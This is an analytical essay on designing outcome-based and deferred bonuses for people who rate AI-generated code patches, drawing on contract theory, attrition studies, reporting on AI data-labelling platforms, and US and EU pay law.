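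| Standard | Worse rate | Settled approvals needed | Full-time weeks of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70 | 1 |
| 10% | 15% | 250 | 3 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 100 |

Three weeks of work is feasible for a full-time rater, although the payer then has to wait for the outcomes. It isn't feasible for raters like those in NVIDIA's dataset, who contributed some 20 to 30 ratings each. Even with 250 approvals per rater, the payer will make many mistakes. If 900 of 1,000 raters are exactly at the standard and 100 are at 15%, the payer will flag about 80 of the worse raters and 45 of the others, so more than a third of the flagged raters will have met the standard.

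This problem arose in practice when England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in 2013. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely these figures were to reveal a bad surgeon. The median bowel-cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. Over that many operations, a surgeon with three times that death rate had only about a 20% chance of being detected. For thyroid surgery, where 0.08% of patients died, most surgeons wouldn't operate often enough in a whole career for even a fivefold death rate to be detected. All but one surgeon were rated acceptable based on the published figures, but Harrison and colleagues warn that these ratings are not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

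Expert checks can need large samples too. Liu and colleagues, who proposed showing raters some pairs twice, calculated how many of a rater's choices an expert would have to check to tell whether the rater was paying attention. In three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test needed 100 to 500 choices, because most comparisons were so close that attentive people disagree on them.

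### Rare, severe harms

Suppose 1% of patches contain a flaw that eventually exposes customers' data. Careful raters miss 10% of these flaws and careless raters miss 20%, so a leak follows about 0.1% of careful raters' approvals and 0.2% of careless raters' approvals. The payer would need two years of full-time rating work to tell a careful rater from a careless one.

The bonus also gives raters almost no reason to be careful. A check that cuts the risk of a leak from 0.2% to 0.1% raises the average value of a $10 bonus by one cent. A rater who would pay 70 cents to avoid the check would need a bonus of $700 per patch, and the payer would owe it for 99.9% of patches. If a leak costs $1 million, the check is worth $1,000 to the developer, but it would be far cheaper to pay for the check directly and audit whether raters did it.

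Archived cases are more promising because the payer can choose how many contain the flaw. If every patch in the test is flawed, the payer needs about 70 cases, instead of 8,000 approvals, to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%. The payer would also need to include some sound patches, or a rater could pass by rejecting everything. Raters who see a leak every few patches will look harder for leaks than they do in ordinary work, so the test measures their skill better than their everyday vigilance. A developer also may not have 70 such flaws on record.

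The penalty for a missed flaw should grow with the damage only if the amount of damage is evidence of how careful the rater was. This follows from the informativeness principle, which Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. Under this principle, pay should depend on an extra piece of information only if it reveals more about what the worker did. He gives the example of a homeowner who can make a break-in less likely but can't affect how much the burglars take. The best insurance contract charges the homeowner a fixed amount for any break-in and covers all the damage. If a careful rater couldn't have known whether a leak would affect ten customers or ten million, the penalty should likewise be the same for both. If the rater could have told from the code, the size of the leak is evidence about the rater's care and can affect pay.

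### The price of risk

The risk premium is the amount of average income that someone would give up to avoid having their pay depend on luck. In the standard model that Holmström describes, it is

$$\text{risk premium} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

where *α* is the bonus rate (the share of the measured result that goes to the worker), *σ*² is the variance of that result, and *ρ* is the worker's aversion to risk. Doubling the bonus rate quadruples the premium. The employer ends up paying it, because workers would otherwise turn the contract down. The bonus rate that is best for the two of them together is

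$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1+\rho\,\sigma^2 c''}$$

where *c″* is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly to the worker. If results contain no luck, the rate is 1 and the worker bears the full gain or loss. Noisier results call for a weaker bonus.

Suppose a rater approves 100 patches a month and each defect costs the developer $100. If the rater bore that whole cost, they would prevent five defects a month, worth $500. If they bore half of it, they would prevent half as many. Their *ρ* is 0.001 per dollar, which means they would pay about $5 to avoid a coin toss for $100. Following up patches is expensive, so the payer may track only some of them and scale up the results to estimate the whole month's losses. With a failure rate of about 10%, the model gives:

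| Approvals tracked | Standard deviation of estimated losses | Best bonus rate | Deduction per tracked failure | Defects prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300 | 85% | $85 | 4.2 |
| 25 | $600 | 58% | $233 | 2.9 |
| 10 | $949 | 36% | $357 | 1.8 |

Pooling 100 outcomes makes a strong bonus affordable. If the payer tracks only ten, each tracked failure costs the rater four times as much, but the rater has less reason to be careful because most failures go untracked. With ten tracked approvals and the bonus rate still at 100%, the risk premium would be $450 a month. The rater's extra effort would cost another $250, so the scheme would cost $700 to save $500.

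Real employers don't clearly behave as the model predicts. Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, observed that performance pay tends to be more common, not less, where results are more uncertain. Chowdhury and Karakostas (2019), in *An experimental investigation of the 'tenuous trade-off' between risk and incentives*, report that only four of the 26 field studies he collected found the predicted relationship. Prendergast suggests that employers in uncertain settings leave more decisions to their workers, and may then pay for results because they don't know what the workers should be doing. A developer who can't tell in advance which patch is safe has the same problem.

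Laboratory tests support the direction of the model's prediction but not its size. Chowdhury and Karakostas had 360 students play employers and employees. When luck affected the employees' results, employers offered higher fixed wages and lower piece rates, as predicted. The model predicted a cut of a third, but *Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernán-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) puts the actual cut at 12.7%. In an earlier experiment, reported by Corgnet and Hernán-Gonzalez in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, the cut was 8.1%. Workers in that experiment also unexpectedly produced more when luck played a part, perhaps to protect themselves against bad luck. In the 2023 experiment, people stated the lowest fixed pay they would accept alongside a risky bonus, and even some who liked risk wanted more fixed pay when luck played a larger role. A payer should therefore expect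 raters to want compensation for luck, but shouldn't set a bonus from the formula alone.

### Proportional pay or a pass mark

The payer can add up a rater's results and pay in proportion, or set a pass mark and pay a single bonus to everyone who reaches it. Liu and colleagues compare the two for people who rate AI outputs. Their benchmark is a company that can see exactly how careful a rater is, and so can pay for care without exposing the rater to luck. A real company has to rely on a limited number of checks, so it gets less for its money. They prove how fast this shortfall shrinks as the checks accumulate:

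| Contract | Shortfall shrinks in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Linear (each passed check adds the same amount) | 1/(*In*) |
| Pass-or-fail bonus | 1/√(*In* log *n*) |

Here *n* is the number of checked samples that count towards the rater's pay. *I*, the Fisher information, measures how much one check reveals about the rater's care. It is high when a little more care clearly raises the chance of passing, and low when passing is mostly luck. Halving the shortfall requires going from 100 checks to 200 under linear pay, or to about 320 with a pass mark. No contract improves at a faster rate than the linear one.

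The $10 bonus for each sound patch is already a linear contract, and a payer who uses it should not replace it with a pass mark, such as a $900 bonus for having no more than ten failures in 100. Pass marks also encourage manipulation. Holmström describes a salesperson who has already met this month's target, or can no longer reach it, and saves the remaining sales for next month. A rater about to miss the pass mark could similarly gamble on risky patches. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, prove that linear pay is the most profitable contract for an employer whose workers can gamble in this way, are indifferent to risk and can't owe the employer money.

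The larger difficulty for outcome pay is that *I* is small. In the example with failure rates of 10% and 15%, full care raises the chance that an approval holds up by only five percentage points. Showing raters the same pair twice gives much more information, though about attention rather than foresight. If attentive raters repeat their answer 99% of the time and inattentive ones 50%, one repeated pair carries about as much information as 100 outcomes for a rater who pays attention to 80% of the work. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, *I* for outcomes is about 30 times lower than with 10% and 15%.

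These results describe how fast the shortfall shrinks but not its size, so they don't prove that linear pay is better for a rater with only ten outcomes. They also assume that raters dislike risk. If a rater cares only about average pay, the company doesn't have to pay extra for exposing them to luck, and even a single check can be enough for the ideal contract.

### Pooling, difficulty and teams

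Pooling outcomes works best when they are independent. A single faulty update to a shared library might break 30 patches and make the rater who approved them look careless. If the correlation between any two of a rater's 100 outcomes is 0.05, the 100 outcomes provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, so a payer should spread each rater's work across projects and count failures with a common cause as one failure.

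Raters also get work of different difficulty. Suppose that even with careful rating, 20% of approved patches fail on hard tasks and 5% on easy ones. A rater whose work is 80% hard will have a failure rate of 17%, while an equally good colleague whose work is 20% hard will have a rate of 8%. Under the earlier test, the payer would flag the first rater about 96% of the time and almost never flag the second. Comparing each rater's failures with the number expected for their tasks removes this unfairness but very little of the luck, because with an even mix of hard and easy tasks, differences in difficulty account for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

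The payer has to adjust the bonus for the task, not for the patch the rater chose. If it adjusts for patch A's 30% risk, a rater earns the same on average by choosing A or B, and the bonus no longer rewards foresight. Holmström similarly argues that removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would take out much of the luck but also distort their investment decisions. He adds that comparing colleagues who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion.

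When the numbers for each rater are too small, the payer can judge the team instead. Harrison and colleagues recommend this for surgery. They would analyse rare events mainly by hospital and judge individuals on more common outcomes. Jenny Neuburger, who worked on an earlier study of the same problem, gives similar advice in *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*, a statement from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Eighty raters who each approve 100 patches a month would produce, in one month, the 8,000 approvals needed to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. That would help a developer judge whether the whole project is safe.

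Team pay wouldn't help the payer find one careless rater. If one member of a team of ten has a 15% failure rate and the other nine have 10%, the team's rate rises only to 10.5%, and the payer would need more than 22,000 approvals to notice. Team pay also weakens each member's incentive. Board Agenda's *Executive pay research shares Nobel prize* (2016) quotes the Nobel organisation as saying that team members can "free-ride on the efforts of others". If ten raters share every $10 bonus equally, each gets only $1 of the bonus for their own approval. Raising the bonus to $100 restores the original incentive, but each rater's monthly pay then varies about three times as much as it would with a $10 bonus for their own approvals alone. Team pay is therefore better suited to raters who review one another's work than to raters who work separately.

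### Judging the reasoning

A payer could also ask raters to explain their choices and have a reviewer grade the explanations. The informativeness principle implies that the grade should affect pay if it reveals anything about the rater's care that the outcomes don't. *The Performance Pay Nobel* (2016), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes such a wage, with one bonus for output and another for a subjective evaluation, each weighted according to how noisy it is. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, each measure's weight should be inversely proportional to the variance of its error.

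If a careless rater with a 15% failure rate scores 0 for care and a careful rater with a 10% failure rate scores 1, a score estimated from 100 outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.6. If a reviewer who reads ten explanations can grade the rater on the same scale with a standard deviation of 0.3, the grade has a quarter of the variance and should get 80% of the weight. This calculation covers only random error. If the reviewer consistently overlooks slow defects, as an auditor might, the grade will be biased despite its low variance, and outcomes should get more weight than the formula gives them.

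The reviewer should grade the explanation without knowing how the patch turned out. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people a story about a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and probably lengthen his life, but kills 8% of patients. Half read that the operation had succeeded and half that it had failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate at 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the information available beforehand was the same. The bias also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count (1.71 against 0.96). The experiment used only one story, and it wasn't about raters. But a reviewer with the same bias would mark down a sensible approval because the patch had crashed, and the same bad luck would count against the rater twice. Aiyer and colleagues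 cite earlier research in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions reduced the bias, so explanations may help reviewers even when they know the outcome.

### Paying for luck

Outcome pay rewards luck, and raters could object to that. Suppose a careful rater's approvals fail 10% of the time and a careless rater's fail 15% of the time. If each approves ten patches, the careless rater earns at least as much in outcome bonuses about half the time. If each approves 100, this still happens about one time in six.

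In Holmström's model, the best contract pays more for results that point to high effort. The employer doesn't need to infer effort from those results, because it offered a contract that made effort worthwhile and already expects the worker to have made it. On this view, a bonus exists to make checking worthwhile before anyone knows how the patch will turn out, not to judge the rater afterward. It can serve that purpose even if some of the money later goes to careless people.

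This is a good defence of a bonus that raters accepted in advance and whose average compensates them for the risk, but a poor one of dismissing or promoting people on the same evidence. Real raters differ in skill, so a payer deciding whom to keep must judge individuals, and needs the hundreds of outcomes calculated above. Being compensated on average also doesn't help a rater who can't pay the rent after an unlucky month, and such raters may leave.

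Holmström came to favour weak incentives inside firms. When an easily measured task competes for a worker's time with one that is hard to measure, an employer can improve work on the hard-to-measure task by paying less for the other. If one task can't be measured at all and the two compete fully for the worker's time, it is best to pay no bonus for either. A payer with only a few noisy outcomes per rater may therefore gain more by ending bonuses for volume than by adding a bonus for outcomes.

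## Waiting for pay and keeping raters

A rater who leaves a project in March may never collect a bonus that depends on how a patch performs until August. Late pay therefore affects who takes the job, who stays and whom the payer can still reach when the bonus is due, as well as how carefully people work. Journalists have described raters' contracts in some detail, but most figures on dropout come from online studies that did not involve paid rating of AI outputs.

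### A bonus that leavers lose

Suppose the payer settles a $10 bonus after six months and pays nothing to raters who have left by then. If 10% of the remaining raters leave each month, only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%, are still there at settlement. For a rater with a chance *u* of leaving in any month, a bonus of *b* is worth

$$b \times D \times (1-u)^6$$

today. A rater with a *D* of 0.7 for six months would value the $10 at $7 if leavers could keep it. Forfeiture lowers that value:

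| Raters who leave each month | Still there after six months | Value today of the $10 bonus | Bonus needed to offset forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | $6.20 | $11.29 |
| 5% | 74% | $5.15 | $13.60 |
| 10% | 53% | $3.72 | $18.82 |
| 20% | 26% | $1.84 | $38.15 |

In the earlier $10-or-$5 contract, careful checking earned an extra $1 per patch, and the rater would have paid 70 cents to avoid the work. If 10% of raters leave each month, that $1 is worth 53 cents to a perfectly patient rater and 37 cents to one with a *D* of 0.7, so neither has enough reason to check carefully.

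The payer can raise payments to offset forfeiture without spending more on average, because fewer raters collect them. But a rater who has already accepted another job for next month still has no financial reason to check anything, while a colleague who is sure to stay has almost twice the intended incentive.

Forfeiture gives raters a reason to stay. A careful rater who judges 100 patches a month would have about $5,400 in pending bonuses after six months. But forfeiture also gives the payer a reason to end contracts shortly before settlement.

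Delay also affects who joins. Suppose one platform pays a flat $60 an hour and another pays $50 an hour plus bonuses that average $10 an hour and arrive six months later. To a rater with a *D* of 0.7 and a 10% monthly chance of leaving, those bonuses are worth only $3.72 an hour. The second platform would have to offer bonuses of about $27 an hour to compete, even before compensating the rater for the role of luck in the bonuses. Its offer appeals more to people who expect to stay and don't need the money soon.

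### Impatience, lack of cash and doubt

Three raters might each value $10 in six months at $6 today, for different reasons. One prefers to have money sooner. Another wouldn't mind waiting but has rent due and could borrow only at a high interest rate. The third is in no hurry but thinks there is a 40% chance the payer will never pay.

A payer can test for these differences between raters. Placing the money with a trusted third party should mainly affect the rater who doubts the payer, and an interest-free advance should mainly help the one with rent due. The payer could also offer a choice between $10 in six months and a slightly larger sum in seven. Today's rent doesn't affect that choice, and a fixed doubt about the payer applies equally to both dates, so a rater who still demands a large increase is probably impatient. The choice can't separate impatience from doubt that grows with time,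 because a rater who sees a 5% risk each month that the platform will close chooses the same way as one who discounts later money by 5% a month.

Dykstra (2024), in *Patience Across Payday*, studied 1,229 Mechanical Turk workers who received a monthly paycheck from another job. Each had a 1% chance of winning $50 and chose whether to receive any winnings on a payday at least a month away or three weeks after that payday. About 34% chose the later date, even though waiting earned no interest.

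People who were short of cash were, if anything, more willing to wait. Eight days before payday, 68% of participants reported being low on cash, compared with 57% the day after payday. Those asked eight days before were also 11.8 percentage points more likely to choose the later date than those asked the day after. Dykstra's explanation is that running low reminded them that they would probably run low again. The finding is only suggestive, because the other groups asked before payday didn't differ clearly from the group asked just after it, and the instructions had pointed out that later money might help. Still, a payer could be wrong to treat every cash-strapped rater as impatient, and letting raters choose which day of the month a bonus arrives would cost almost nothing.

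Such raters may still be unable to afford a long deferral. About two-thirds of Dykstra's participants turned down even a three-week wait, and only 33% said they could easily raise $2,000 in an emergency. Among the US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. A worker with the survey's median wage and hours would earn $1,885 a month. If a payer held back 20% of that for six months, the worker would be $2,262 behind before the first deferred payment arrived.

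### Projects that end before the outcome

Raters also have good reason to doubt that they will still have the work when a delayed payment is due. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers who train AI. His interviews appear in the 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine mentioned earlier. One worker, Katya, started a project for Mercor that managers paused two days later and then cancelled. A later project, nearly identical but harder, paid her $8 an hour less. Workers on Surge AI's platform, DataAnnotation, often learn that they have lost their jobs when they log in and find no tasks.

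Fowler (2026), in *I Work in Hollywood*, also describes 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months, or a new one about every 12 days. In an excerpt in Longreads (2026), a project's chat channel and shared documents would disappear without any message. A rater locked out like this would have no obvious way to ask about a pending bonus. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes a journalist whose work for xAI ended after six months when the company did not renew her contract. Another worked on an AI editing tool for a year and a half, so some projects outlast a six-month lag.

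These stories don't include a turnover rate, and workers with grievances may be more willing to talk to reporters. But people in the industry told Dzieza that the interruptions result from how AI developers buy data. A developer orders data on a weak point, such as chemistry, then pauses the project to see how the data affects its model. It may then want something different, or nothing more. Intermediaries often don't know what the developer will do next, so they avoid making promises to workers. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time". A six-month bonus would require a long commitment, which these companies try to avoid.

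The best-documented dispute concerns Musen, a project that Mercor ran for Meta. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that it employed some 5,000 people at its peak, and that one contractor recalled managers saying it would continue until the end of the year. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that Mercor told workers on 11 November 2025 that Musen was ending. Mercor soon offered them places on a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, and said the new project would provide steadier work and earnings. Even if it did, workers who had been promised work until the end of the year and lost it seven weeks early would probably put less trust in a promise about the next six months.

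Under outcome pay, raters would also have to trust the payer if it reported a defect and withheld the bonus. Confidentiality rules often prevent raters from knowing which company will use their work, so they couldn't check whether patch A really crashed. An independent record of outcomes would help, but the developer would have to reveal more about its code than it usually does.

Workers ask questions about even short delays in pay. Mercor's help page has an entry for workers whose payment is marked as paid but hasn't reached their account. It explains that the payment processor holds the first payout for seven days and that banks can take another three to seven business days.

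### How many people come back

Online studies that survey the same people more than once give a rough idea of how many people a payer could still reach later. In *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, Qureshi, Hays and Herman (2024) followed 1,678 people with back pain and offered them $5 for each follow-up survey of about 25 minutes. For *A gateway conspiracy?*, researchers invited 475 Mechanical Turk workers back six months after a ten-minute survey. The study in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lasted 21 days, with another survey four weeks later. The review *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* includes a study that contacted workers again after 13 months.

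| Study | Time since the start | Still taking part | Equivalent monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot study | 7 weeks | 73% | 18% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | 3 months | 59% | 16% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | 6 months | 42% | 13% |
| *A gateway conspiracy?* | 6 months | 23% | 22% |
| Study in the Mechanical Turk review | 13 months | 47% | 6% |

More demanding studies can lose people faster. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) asked participants to use a chatbot every day for four weeks, and 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled completed the study. Some of that loss was due to strict rules, such as excluding anyone who missed three days in a row.

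People who ignore a survey invitation may still be on the platform. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* cites an estimate that half of Mechanical Turk's participants are replaced every 12 to 18 months. That is a loss of only 4% to 6% a month, which would leave 71% to 79% of participants after six months. People are also more likely to answer a message about money they have already earned than an offer of $5 for more work.

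The relevant dropout rate depends on the contract. If the payer automatically sends the bonus to a bank account, it will probably reach most raters. If raters must still be working on the same project to collect it, the share who do could be well below the 42% in the back-pain study, because many projects won't last six months. Raters can also stop working while still enrolled, like one journalist in the Reuters Institute's article who was registered with an AI-training company but no longer took tasks.

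Long forecasting contests are a closer parallel because their participants also wait for outcomes. One US government tournament ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015, and its questions stayed open for weeks or months. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) notes that some forecasters took part in all four seasons and others in only one.

### Who remains

Dropout can make a scheme look effective when it has changed nobody. Suppose a payer assigns 100 raters to flat pay and another 100 to a late bonus. In each group, half the raters have an implied discount weight *d* of 0.8 and choose patch B, and half have a *d* of 0.4 and choose patch A. No one's *d* changes, but some raters leave:

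| | Raters left with *d* = 0.8 | Raters left with *d* = 0.4 | Average *d* | Share choosing patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Late bonus | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 67% |

The late bonus drove away more of the raters who cared less about later costs. Those who stayed therefore cared more on average, but the bonus didn't make individual raters care more.

This happens only if the raters who refuse to wait for money also tend to give less weight to later costs for users, and they may not. Augenblick and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's present bias over money and their present bias over work, although neither is *d*. If the late bonus had driven out equal numbers of both kinds of rater, the average would have stayed at 0.60 and the payer would just have had fewer raters.

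An experiment can put limits on how much selective dropout affects its results. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had five groups of about 169 people judge claims. In two groups, 25 and 17 people quit during the briefing, compared with 10 or 11 in each of the others. According to the paper, the people who finished in those two groups may have been more patient or motivated. To allow for this, the researchers removed the excess finishers from the comparison groups, first those with the highest scores and then those with the lowest.

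The same method works for the raters in the table. Eighty people stayed under flat pay and 60 under the late bonus, so researchers would remove 20 from the flat-pay group. If they remove the 20 with the lowest *d*, that group's average rises to 0.67 and the effect of the bonus disappears. If they remove the 20 with the highest *d*, the average falls to 0.53 and the effect is 0.13. The true effect could be anywhere from 0 to 0.13. The method assumes that everyone who stays under the bonus would also have stayed under flat pay, which is doubtful if people who leave lose thousands of dollars.

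A payer can't safely guess which group will lose more people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants had to stop using AI assistants for an assigned period, which was one day for the control group. Only 74% of the control group finished, compared with 86% of the treatment group. Comparing each rater's choices with their own earlier choices avoids much of the problem, provided the payer measured *d* before introducing the bonus.

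Selection also matters after the experiment ends, because the developer trains its model on the judgments of whoever remains. Dykstra found that women were 10.1 percentage points more likely than men to accept later payment, and people over 35 were 12.5 points more likely than younger people. In the back-pain study, those who kept responding were older and had fewer health conditions. The evidence that richer people are better able to wait is mixed. Willingness to wait was unrelated to income in Dykstra's experiment, and people with low and high incomes both stayed in the back-pain study more often than those with middle incomes.

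A pool of older and more patient raters might do no harm when rating code, but it could when rating financial advice. Someone who has had to choose between rent and a car repair may notice that a chatbot's savings plan is impossible to follow, but may also be among the first to leave if pay comes late.

Qureshi and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by giving more weight to remaining participants who resembled those who had left. This brought the demographic mix close to the original, but larger differences in reported pain remained. Someone paying raters could similarly match them by age and education and still miss differences in how they judge advice.

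### Legal limits on deferring pay

In the United States, employees have a right to the minimum wage and overtime pay, while contractors lack the same protections, according to Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, the guide for clients mentioned earlier. Mercor recommends hiring raters as contractors because the length of projects is unpredictable.

For most employees, the pay due on each regular payday has to reach the minimum wage, so a bonus that might arrive in six months can't make up for a shortfall now. A promised bonus also generally counts towards the rate used to calculate overtime, so the employer would have to recalculate overtime for the weeks in which the rater earned it.

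Whether raters are contractors is in dispute. Dzieza reports three class actions against Mercor within six months, and similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI, which was settling. All accuse the companies of controlling workers so closely that the workers should count as employees. The $16 rate that replaced Musen's $21 was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, which is lawful only if the workers are contractors. If the courts decide they are employees, a platform that deferred part of their basic pay as a bonus could owe back wages.

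Prompt-payment laws in New York and California seem to allow a six-month bonus for freelance raters if the written contract fixes the settlement date. Promising to pay "once outcomes are known" would be much riskier. New York's Freelance Isn't Free Act, in force since August 2024, covers most freelance work worth at least $800. The client must pay by the date in the contract, or within 30 days of completion if the contract gives no date. California has had a similar rule since 2025 for many professional services worth at least $250.

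The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers can also demand written reasons when an automated system denies them pay, which could easily apply to a program that withholds bonuses after detecting a defect. The directive sets no limit on how long a platform may defer a bonus, so that depends on each country's wage law.

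### Making the wait easier

The simplest way to protect raters is to pay the bonus on top of an adequate wage instead of taking it out of the wage. Raters who receive their usual hourly rate while they wait for the bonus won't fall behind on rent because of the scheme. A higher wage doesn't directly make checking more worthwhile, but it may raise the *D* of raters who discount the bonus only because they are short of cash.

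The payer can also change what happens when a rater leaves. Here are five versions of the $10-or-$5 contract for a rater who judges 100 patches a month, has a *D* of 0.7 for six months and has a 10% chance of leaving each month:

| Design | Value today of checking a patch | Bonuses owed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers lose pending bonuses | $0.37 | $5,400 |
| Leavers get an average bonus on their last day | $0.37 | $5,400 |
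| Leavers get their actual bonuses on the usual date | $0.70 | $5,400 |
| The same, with bonuses half the size | $0.35 | $2,700 |
| Bonuses on archived cases, settled within a week | About $1.00 | About $200 |

Paying leavers an average bonus on their last day helps those who need the money, but it gives raters no more incentive than forfeiture does, because a leaver's pay no longer depends on whether the patches hold up. Letting leavers collect their actual bonuses on the usual date almost doubles the value of checking. The payer only has to keep each leaver's bank details and a record of what they approved. The payer could also advance part of the money to a leaver who needs it and settle the rest later.

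Halving the bonuses halves both the money raters wait for and their incentive to check. At 35 cents, this rater wouldn't do a check that feels like 70 cents' worth of effort, though a quicker check might still be worthwhile. Small bonuses are therefore safer for raters but can't motivate much tedious work.

Archived cases do best in the table because *D* and dropout have little time to reduce the payment. The figures assume that one patch in ten is archived, that the payer multiplies the stakes on those patches by ten, and that raters can't tell which patches are archived. A rater whose project ends after two weeks can still collect nearly everything, and a rater who doubts that the payer will pay finds out within days.
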